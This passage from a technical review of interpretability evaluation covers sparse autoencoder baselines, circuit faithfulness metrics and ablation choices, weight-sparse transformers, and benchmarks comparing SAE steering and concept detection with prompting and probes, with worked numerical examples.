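The gaps also look larger when scores are compared with a realistic baseline. Karvonen and colleagues found that single entries of the residual stream, without any SAE, score about 0.65 on sparse probing at the same layer. The frozen encoder's latents are no better than these raw activations, and the soft-frozen decoder's are barely better. The frozen decoder gets a little over half of the fully trained SAE's improvement over this baseline.

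RAVEL also has a high baseline, because an edit that changes nothing scores 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an average of 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is not far above that. At a later layer of the same model, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The near-ties there show only that the edits hardly worked for any version.

### What a near-tie shows

The autointerp result is the most convincing of the three. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so guessing would score 0.5, and the scores of 0.87 and 0.90 are far above that. However, the result comes from a single run with 200 latents per SAE. The frozen encoder did much worse: only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

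If an SAE that could not have found the model's features scores 0.87, a fully trained SAE's score of 0.90 is only weak evidence that it has found them. But the near-tie doesn't show that the fully trained SAE failed, since it may have learned the right directions and the test may not measure this. Korznikov and colleagues draw the same distinction and present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

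The argument also depends on how little the restricted SAEs could learn. Even with a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn to fire on meaningful inputs, so good scores on sparse probing and autointerp are unsurprising. Shuffling the decoder showed that neither score depends on the decoder's directions.

The soft-frozen decoder's directions can still move substantially during training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of its 73,728 directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match but not a partial one. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore have learned a good deal about the model's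 features, which may explain why it did so well at causal editing.

Tightening the limit somewhat supports this reading. When the directions had to keep a similarity of 0.95, causal editing fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and sparse probing from 0.659 to 0.637. These drops are small compared with the fall in explained variance, from 0.785 to 0.691, so Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the tests are insensitive to the quality of the directions. But even at 0.95, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, three times the best random match.

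They also tested whether the gaps could be due to chance, using three training runs of each version at three sites in two language models. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs, the comparisons would have missed some real differences. These measures can often distinguish fully trained SAEs from restricted ones, but the gaps are so small that a score published without a restricted SAE as a baseline is hard to interpret.

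### SAEs trained on random models

Another check trains the SAE as usual but randomises the weights of the model that supplies its activations. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on activations from two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, as they processed about 910,000 CT and MRI images. For comparison, they also trained SAEs on an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

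They measured how well each SAE's latents could identify anatomy in the images. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Explained variance | AUC of latents |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890 to 0.941 | about 0.82 at best |
| DINOv3 | 0.649 to 0.841 | about 0.85 at best |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.587 to 0.915 | 0.606 to 0.651 |

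Some SAEs for the random model reconstructed its activations better than any of the SAEs for DINOv3, yet their latents were far worse at identifying anatomy. High fidelity therefore shows that an SAE can compress a model's activations, but not that those activations contain anything meaningful. The results for the two trained models also support this, since DINOv3 had lower fidelity but slightly better classification than the other.

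Classification passed a check here that reconstruction failed, but this check was easier than the one with partly random SAEs. The random model's activations probably contain much less usable information about anatomy, so even an ideal SAE might have classified images poorly. The result shows that the test can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, but not that it can distinguish a good SAE from a bad one on the same trained model.

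Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison between SAEs for trained and random versions of the language model Pythia-1B. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly better on autointerp. On TPP, the SAEs for the random model scored higher. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the TPP result, because probes on a random model start from a lower accuracy and TPP measures changes in accuracy. Their objection is reasonable, but it also means that TPP scores from two different models can't be compared.

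### Should every latent count equally?

Autointerp averages its scores over randomly chosen latents, so a latent that hardly ever fires counts as much as one that appears in almost every explanation. Zhang and Wang argue that latents should count for more if they contribute more. They measure a latent's share of the total activation on an input,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

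and average it over many inputs. If the active latents have values of 10, 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first has a share of 50%. Zhang and Wang call the average share a latent's "dominance", but it is unrelated to one result dominating another on a frontier, so "activation share" is a safer name.

A few latents supply a disproportionate share of the activation. The SAEs studied had thousands of latents each, but the ten that fired most often in each SAE typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%.

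Zhang and Wang then divided each SAE's latents into four groups by activation share and tested how understandable each group was. In their test, a language model reads a description of a latent and ranks three texts by how strongly they activate it. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The ranking test catches errors that a yes-or-no test can miss. For all 80 artificial latents, it scored the correct description above one that swapped strong and medium activations, while yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

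Latents in the top quarter by activation share had an accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference was small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs and persisted when the researchers compared latents that fired equally often. But Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference, possibly because the ones tested had a high L0.

The overall difference is small, but it can change a comparison between designs. The next table compares the accuracy of the top quarter with the plain average of all four quarters.

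| Design | Top quarter by activation share | Average of all quarters |
|---|---|---|
| P-anneal | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 64.6% |
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 65.9% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| ReLU | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 63.1% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.9% |

TopK beats ReLU and Gated on the plain average but falls behind both in the top quarter. BatchTopK's lead over Gated shrinks from 6.4 percentage points to 0.7. These SAEs come from several models and have different L0s, so the table does not rank the designs fairly, but it does show that an unweighted average can favour a design whose most active latents are relatively hard to understand.

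The most active latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the typical SAE, the most active quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

In one SAE for Pythia-160M, for instance, two latents had directions with a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same next word more likely. They looked like separate concepts because one fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven times together. L0 would not reveal the duplication, because usually only one of them is active.

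Weighting by activation share suits someone who wants to explain a model's typical behaviour, since the most active latents will appear in most explanations. It works less well for someone looking for rare behaviour. A latent that fires strongly on one input in a million has a tiny average share, so it would barely affect a weighted score, even if it were the only sign of a hidden goal. A large activation share also doesn't guarantee a large influence on the output. Reporting scores separately for each group, as Zhang and Wang do, lets users with different aims look at the latents that matter to them.

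## How is faithfulness measured when the explanation is a circuit?

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers keep the circuit running, replace the outputs of everything else in the model, and check whether the model still produces the behaviour. The score depends heavily on the replacement they use. Even a perfect score shows only that the circuit can produce the behaviour, and the intact model may produce it in another way.

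### The same output by a different route

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, first working out Texas and then Austin. An explanation that links "Dallas" directly to "Austin" gives the same output, so it would score perfectly on any test of reconstruction. It fails only when someone intervenes on the model, for example by replacing Texas with California halfway through. The model's answer then changes to Sacramento, and the explanation can't account for this change because it has no Texas step.

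*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this fault in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true computation is known. Cross-layer transcoders, which researchers use to trace circuits, are related to SAEs but reconstruct what several later layers compute. In the toy model, they could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The result matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model produced it.

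### Scoring a circuit

A standard test is indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers choose a measure of the behaviour, $m$, which is usually a difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ as

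$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(C)$ is the result when only the circuit is intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when every component has been replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model on this measure, and 0 means it does only as well as when every component is replaced. The formula has the same form as loss recovered.

There are three common replacements, or ablations. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a dataset. Counterfactual ablation uses the component's output on a similar prompt with one important detail changed, such as "Bob gave an apple to" in place of "John gave an apple to".

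For example, suppose $m$ is the lead of "Mary" over the word "the", and three components add up to produce it.

| Component | This prompt | Average | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| P raises all names | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Q favours the first name | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| R favours the other name when one is repeated | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The full model's lead is 10. With mean ablation, the lead is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 when all three components are replaced, and 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 when only Q is intact. Q's faithfulness is therefore (9 − 7)/(10 − 7) = 0.67. The other scores are calculated the same way.

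| Circuit | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Q alone | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0 |
| R alone | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 |

A different component scores highest under each ablation. Zero ablation gives credit for everything that favours "Mary", including P's signal that a name should come next. Mean ablation supplies P's output even when P is left out of the circuit, because P does the same thing on every prompt, so P gets no credit. The counterfactual prompt also has Mary first, so it supplies Q's output too, and only R gets credit.

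### How fragile are the scores?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested this sensitivity on the best-known circuit, which performs indirect object identification in GPT-2. The paper that introduced the circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, using mean ablation on whole components and only at particular token positions.

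Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. With the original token positions, the median score was well over 100%, even though this version best matches the circuit its discoverers described. Counterfactual ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered the score.

The faithfulness score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Computing percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

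Matching the model on one prompt isn't enough either. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit could compute a very different function that happens to agree with the model on that prompt. The most informative report would therefore give both the average and the spread over many prompts.

The choice of ablation can also change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its true circuit should have been clear. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. The circuit can omit it under counterfactual ablation, which preserves the information because positions are the same in every prompt.

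Three automatic methods seemed to miss part of the true circuit because they searched with counterfactual ablation, while the reference circuit used to score them assumed zero ablation. When the reference circuit assumed the same ablation as the methods, and all three methods searched over connections, they recovered the circuit perfectly.

A circuit's measured faithfulness still depends on how the rest of the model is ablated. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests a circuit of 189 attention heads that helps a model learn labels from examples in its prompt. When the labels are rare words, the intact model has a margin of 1.14 in favour of the correct label. The circuit alone has a margin of 1.26 (11% higher) with counterfactual ablation and 1.62 (42% higher) with mean ablation.

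### Turning a frontier into an area

A larger circuit can usually be more faithful, and the whole model is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Circuit size and faithfulness therefore form a frontier, much like L0 and fidelity for SAEs. Mueller and colleagues measure the faithfulness of each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the curve in two ways. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

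$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Both areas are estimated by joining the measured points with straight lines.

The two can disagree because some components lower the score for the right answer. If three components contribute 6, 4 and −5, the full model scores 5. A circuit without the third component scores 10, so its faithfulness with zero ablation is 10/5 = 2. In the next example, method Y finds circuits that leave out such components, while method X finds circuits that match the model.

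| Method | f at 0% | f at 20% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Useless until complete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Y scores much higher on CPR, but its CMD is no better than that of a method whose circuits do nothing. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining the model's whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. CMD suits most safety work better. If a model encodes an answer but one component suppresses it, an investigator needs to find that component, and a method tuned for CPR would tend to leave it out.

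Like hypervolume, both areas depend on the scale of the size axis. The ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the areas use a linear one. Circuits with more than half of the connections therefore account for half of the score. Circuits with under 1% account for only a hundredth of it, even though a person has the best chance of understanding the smallest circuits. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 0.5% of the connections and everything from 1% upwards would have a CMD below 0.01.

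### Which methods led

*MIB* covers eleven combinations of model and task, and the tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The table averages the published scores of the methods that ran on all eleven. Where a method offers a choice of ablation, the table uses the scores for counterfactual ablation.

| Method | Average CMD | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
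| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| NAP-IG | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Information flow routes | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Random circuits | 0.72 | 0.27 |

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. The two IG versions average the gradient over several steps between the counterfactual prompt and the original. NAP-IG does the same for components instead of connections. The information flow routes method looks for components whose output resembles the next component's input, without intervening in the model.

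EAP-IG-inputs led on both measures, but by only about 0.01 on CMD. In some individual results, the ranking of methods reversed between the two measures. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, NAP-IG had the best CPR (1.87, against 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs) but a much worse CMD (0.33, against 0.14). Mueller and colleagues also built different circuits for the two measures, choosing the most helpful connections for CPR and the most influential ones, helpful or harmful, for CMD.

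The benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which favours methods that also use it to find circuits. On GPT-2's indirect object task, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual ablation and 0.29 with mean ablation.

Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small transformer that they had trained to implement a known circuit, so they could measure directly how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. EAP-IG-activations did best, at 0.81. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71, tied for sixth of ten methods with information flow routes, which had done little better than random circuits on CMD. Results from one artificial model aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the method with the best faithfulness scores may not be the best at finding the true circuit.

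In a later competition on the same benchmark, different methods won on each measure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method that averages the importance scores of four others had the strongest CPR. The method scored 2.43 on GPT-2's indirect object task, where EAP-IG-inputs had scored 1.89.

Another entry, singled out for its CMD, drops connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. Its CMD beat the averaging method's by only 0.01 on the indirect object task, and was 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, far worse than plain EAP's. That test has only 50 questions, so part of the gap may be noise.

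### Completeness and minimality

A faithfulness score doesn't show whether a circuit leaves out a backup component. If components A and B can each produce the right answer alone, a circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1, and so does a circuit containing only B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines the resulting problem, in which two circuits with little overlap are equally faithful on the same task.

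Completeness tests for backups by removing the circuit and keeping everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit. Despite the name, the ideal score is 0, because nothing outside a complete circuit should be able to do the task. The circuit with only A scores 1, since B takes over, and the circuit with both scores 0. If components simply add up, as P, Q and R do, a circuit's faithfulness and completeness always sum to 1. Completeness therefore provides new information only when components interact.

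*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) extends this test to a whole frontier by removing circuits of each size and plotting the damage beside the usual faithfulness curve. A damage score of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as replacing everything.

A good completeness score can still be misleading. Suppose A and B both depend on a third component, S. The circuit of S and A has a faithfulness of 1. Removing this circuit also disables B, so its completeness is 0. Both scores are perfect, but the circuit leaves out B. Mueller and colleagues omit completeness from *MIB* for a similar reason: damaging part of a mechanism is often enough to ruin performance. Disabling only A in both the model and the circuit would reveal B, because the model would still answer correctly and the circuit would not.

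Minimality requires a circuit to contain nothing unnecessary, and it often conflicts with completeness. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin. The circuit needed 189 heads to account for the behaviour within the layers studied, and the paper acknowledges that this is not sparse. Minimality doesn't distinguish A from B in the earlier example either, because each is a circuit of one component.

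*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures minimality as the share of connections kept. It also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This check is useful but easy to pass, since random circuits usually recover almost nothing.

A circuit's size also depends on the units it is built from. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that circuits made of a model's own neurons can be about as sparse as those made of SAE latents. Someone who only wants a small circuit may therefore not need an SAE, although SAE latents could still be easier to understand than neurons.

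### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the model instead of the interpretability method. They trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on general text. The quotation mark circuit had nine connections.

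The researchers plotted each model's loss on general text against the average size of its circuits. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Increasing the size of the model improved both loss and circuit size.

This frontier compares models, whereas the frontier in *MIB* compares explanations of the same model. If one point dominates another, its model predicts text at least as well and performs the tasks with circuits that are no larger. The comparison doesn't show how to explain an existing ordinary model. The plot also omits compute, and the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of similar ability.

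Neither axis measures faithfulness. The loss threshold requires each circuit to give the right answers, but not to match the model, so it is closer to CPR than to CMD. Gao and colleagues did check that removing the circuits severely damaged performance. They also chose mean ablation over counterfactual ablation because it gave more complete circuits. In one task, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so counterfactual ablation would have missed the part of the circuit that copies the name.

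They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Performance must not drop when researchers swap any two values that supposedly mean the same thing, or when they replace an irrelevant component's output with any value it normally takes.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on three English tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits there too, but the circuits often worked differently from the model. In one case, an attention head that normally focused on a person's name attended equally to every token after pruning. The circuit still performed the task because it kept only the parts of the head that respond to names.

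Drori also tested a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow male names with "is" and female names with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but pruning still found a small circuit for something the model had no reason to learn.

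The most direct evidence came from prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The search used only prompts whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second's. On new prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the 77 successful circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they followed a rule that the model did not use.

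Drori used zero ablation for these results because it gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but now suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful. The smaller circuits appeared to improve the frontier but may have been worse explanations. Drori is criticizing the search for circuits, not sparse training itself, and proposes changing the search to reward faithfulness, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than ordinary ones.

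## Do these measures predict success at detecting and steering behaviour?

SAEs whose latents are easier to understand tend to steer models slightly better, but the link is weak and seems to disappear at high L0. Newer SAE designs generally reconstruct activations better than older ones, but they aren't clearly better for detection. Methods that don't use an SAE usually do better at both tasks, so the case for SAEs increasingly depends on their ability to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

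### Scoring a steered answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, created the benchmark behind most of the steering results below. A steering method pushes a model towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the model answers an ordinary instruction. Another language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them is zero:

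$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, rather than their ordinary average of 1.33, so frequent mentions of the bridge can't make up for gibberish.

The score depends on the steering strength. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering steadily lowered the instruction rating, while the concept rating rose, at least at first. Each method therefore has its own trade-off curve between the two ratings, and the harmonic mean selects one point on it. They chose the strength using five of the ten instructions for each concept and reported the score on the other five, to avoid tuning it on the test data.

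### Ninety SAEs

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs to test whether understandable latents steer better. The SAEs have about 16,000 latents each and cover three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five designs (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and six target L0s from 50 to 820. For each SAE, they averaged the autointerp scores of 100 random latents, then steered with each latent's decoder direction towards the concept in its description.

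They compared the two scores using Kendall's rank coefficient, which checks whether the same SAE is ahead on both measures in each possible pair. If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

For example, four SAEs might have these scores:

| SAE | Autointerp | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.13 |
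| D | 0.84 | 0.18 |

The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and differ only on B and C, because C has the better autointerp score but B steers better. The coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Across all 90 SAEs, the coefficient was 0.298, which means the more understandable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs.

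| Target L0 | Kendall's coefficient | Approximate share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

With only 15 SAEs at each level, two unrelated measures could easily give a coefficient of 0.3 or −0.3. Only the value at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. The decline is more convincing than most of the individual values, since the coefficient averages 0.36 over the three sparsest levels and −0.03 over the three densest.

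A bigger problem is that each level includes five SAEs from each of the three models, so 75 of its 105 pairs compare SAEs for different models. If one model is easy to steer and also has latents that are easy to describe, both measures will favour its SAEs over those for other models, whichever SAE design is better. Comparisons within a single model gave coefficients of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.46, but these mix SAEs with different L0s. None of the reported figures is for a single model at a single L0, so we can't tell whether choosing the more understandable of two designs at the same L0 would improve steering.

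The two tests were also likely to agree somewhat because they use the same descriptions. A bad description makes it hard to predict where the latent fires and sets the wrong target for the steered text. The true relationship between understandability and steering may therefore be even weaker than 0.298.

### Choosing latents that steer

Many latents may not steer at all, which would drag down an SAE's average however understandable the latents are. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for latents with a large effect on the model's next token. They gave the model the words "From my experience," and recorded the highest probability it gave to any next token, then amplified one latent and recorded the highest probability again. Their measure is

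$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}.$$

If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, $\Delta C$ is −1.10. The selected latents had the largest changes in either direction, because a latent can steer by raising or lowering the model's confidence.

Selecting latents raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. But the researchers tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so the gains are inflated if they used the same scores to choose the subset and to report the result.

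After selection, the coefficient between autointerp and steering fell to −0.07, and Wang and colleagues conclude that understandability no longer matters among the latents that steer best. But this second coefficient compares autointerp with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score itself. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE steers better before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the first SAE's is 200%. If the second SAE is also more understandable, this pair counts as a disagreement.

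The autointerp scores came from the 100 random latents, not the selected ones. The result shows that an SAE's average understandability doesn't predict how much it gains from selection. It is still unknown whether the more understandable latents within the selected group steer better.

### SAEs against prompting and simple baselines

AxBench compares SAEs with other ways of controlling a model. Wu and colleagues tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from published descriptions of SAE latents. The supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. The benchmark also tests concept detection, measured by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

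| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights for each concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect and steer at the same time. Difference in means is the steering vector described earlier, computed from two contrasting sets of text.

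Prompting, ReFT-r1 and difference in means dominate the ordinary SAE on these two measures. The linear probe detects concepts far better than the SAE but steers worse. Using labels to choose the SAE latent also improved detection but not steering. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore steer poorly, so a comparison needs separate axes for detection and steering.

Poor descriptions explain part of the SAE's low scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions often focus on single tokens and miss broader ideas. The rise in detection from 0.695 to 0.917 supports this, because it means another latent often detected the concept much better than the one whose description named it.

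### Later results for SAE steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark used the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that respond to particular input from latents that push the model towards particular output. One latent in an early layer responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". A latent in a later layer pushed the model towards the word "hair", and amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

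Their output score identifies the second kind. They find the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most, amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, and measure the model's probability of producing the highest-ranked of those tokens. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. The table shows steering scores for Gemma-2-9B before and after they removed latents with an output score below 0.1.

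| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the new study, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the new study, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from selection, but their scores were already higher than AxBench's before selection. Selection alone multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31, where three-quarters of the rise over AxBench came from some other difference between the studies.

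After selection, the SAE's score covers only concepts with a suitable latent, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all 500. The SAE's higher average doesn't help someone who needs one of the excluded concepts. In a separate experiment, a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the descriptions instead. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the latent that best predicted it. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent. With tags from several of the forums, SAEs for Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA scores in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

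This comparison has a similar weakness. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags than with AxBench's concepts, so the tags were probably easier targets, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on them. Their ratings for the concept alone are more persuasive. SAEs nearly matched prompting on these ratings when both used the same tags, which suggests that the latents produced the topics they were matched to.

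Other work confirms that the choice of latent matters. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it, and recommends adding latents whose directions resemble a probe's, since an SAE may split one concept across several latents. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of candidate latents that did not respond even at the strongest setting ranged from 2.7% at one layer of a model to 46% at a later layer.

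These results suggest that the original gap was too large, but they do not put SAEs ahead of prompting. Prompting has an advantage on this benchmark because developers train models to follow instructions, and the benchmark only requires them to write about a harmless topic. The methods could rank differently in a test where users try to undo the steering, for example with jailbreaks.

### Detection under difficult conditions

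A linear probe can use all the information in an activation, including what the SAE discards, so it should outperform an SAE probe when there is plenty of good data. But an SAE probe might do better when data is poor, because it relies on a few meaningful latents and is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Its SAE probes worked like sparse probing in *SAEBench*, but with 16 or 128 latents. The paper compared them with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

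Most of the tests measured how much someone would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option. The best ordinary classifier was chosen on validation data, and its AUC was measured on test data. The process was then repeated with SAE probes among the candidates. This avoids crediting SAEs for wins that nobody could have predicted without seeing the test data.

With balanced, plentiful data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder:

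| Condition | How they created it | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Changes such as translated text on eight tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

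A latent that detects a phrase well can fail under distribution shift. One latent that fires on mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent's description was accurate for English text but did not mention this limit.

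The results also depended on the strength of the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using every token in a prompt outperformed ordinary probes using only the last token on 19.6% of the tasks tested. That share fell to 8.7% when the baseline also included ordinary probes that could combine information across tokens.

### Detecting harmful intent

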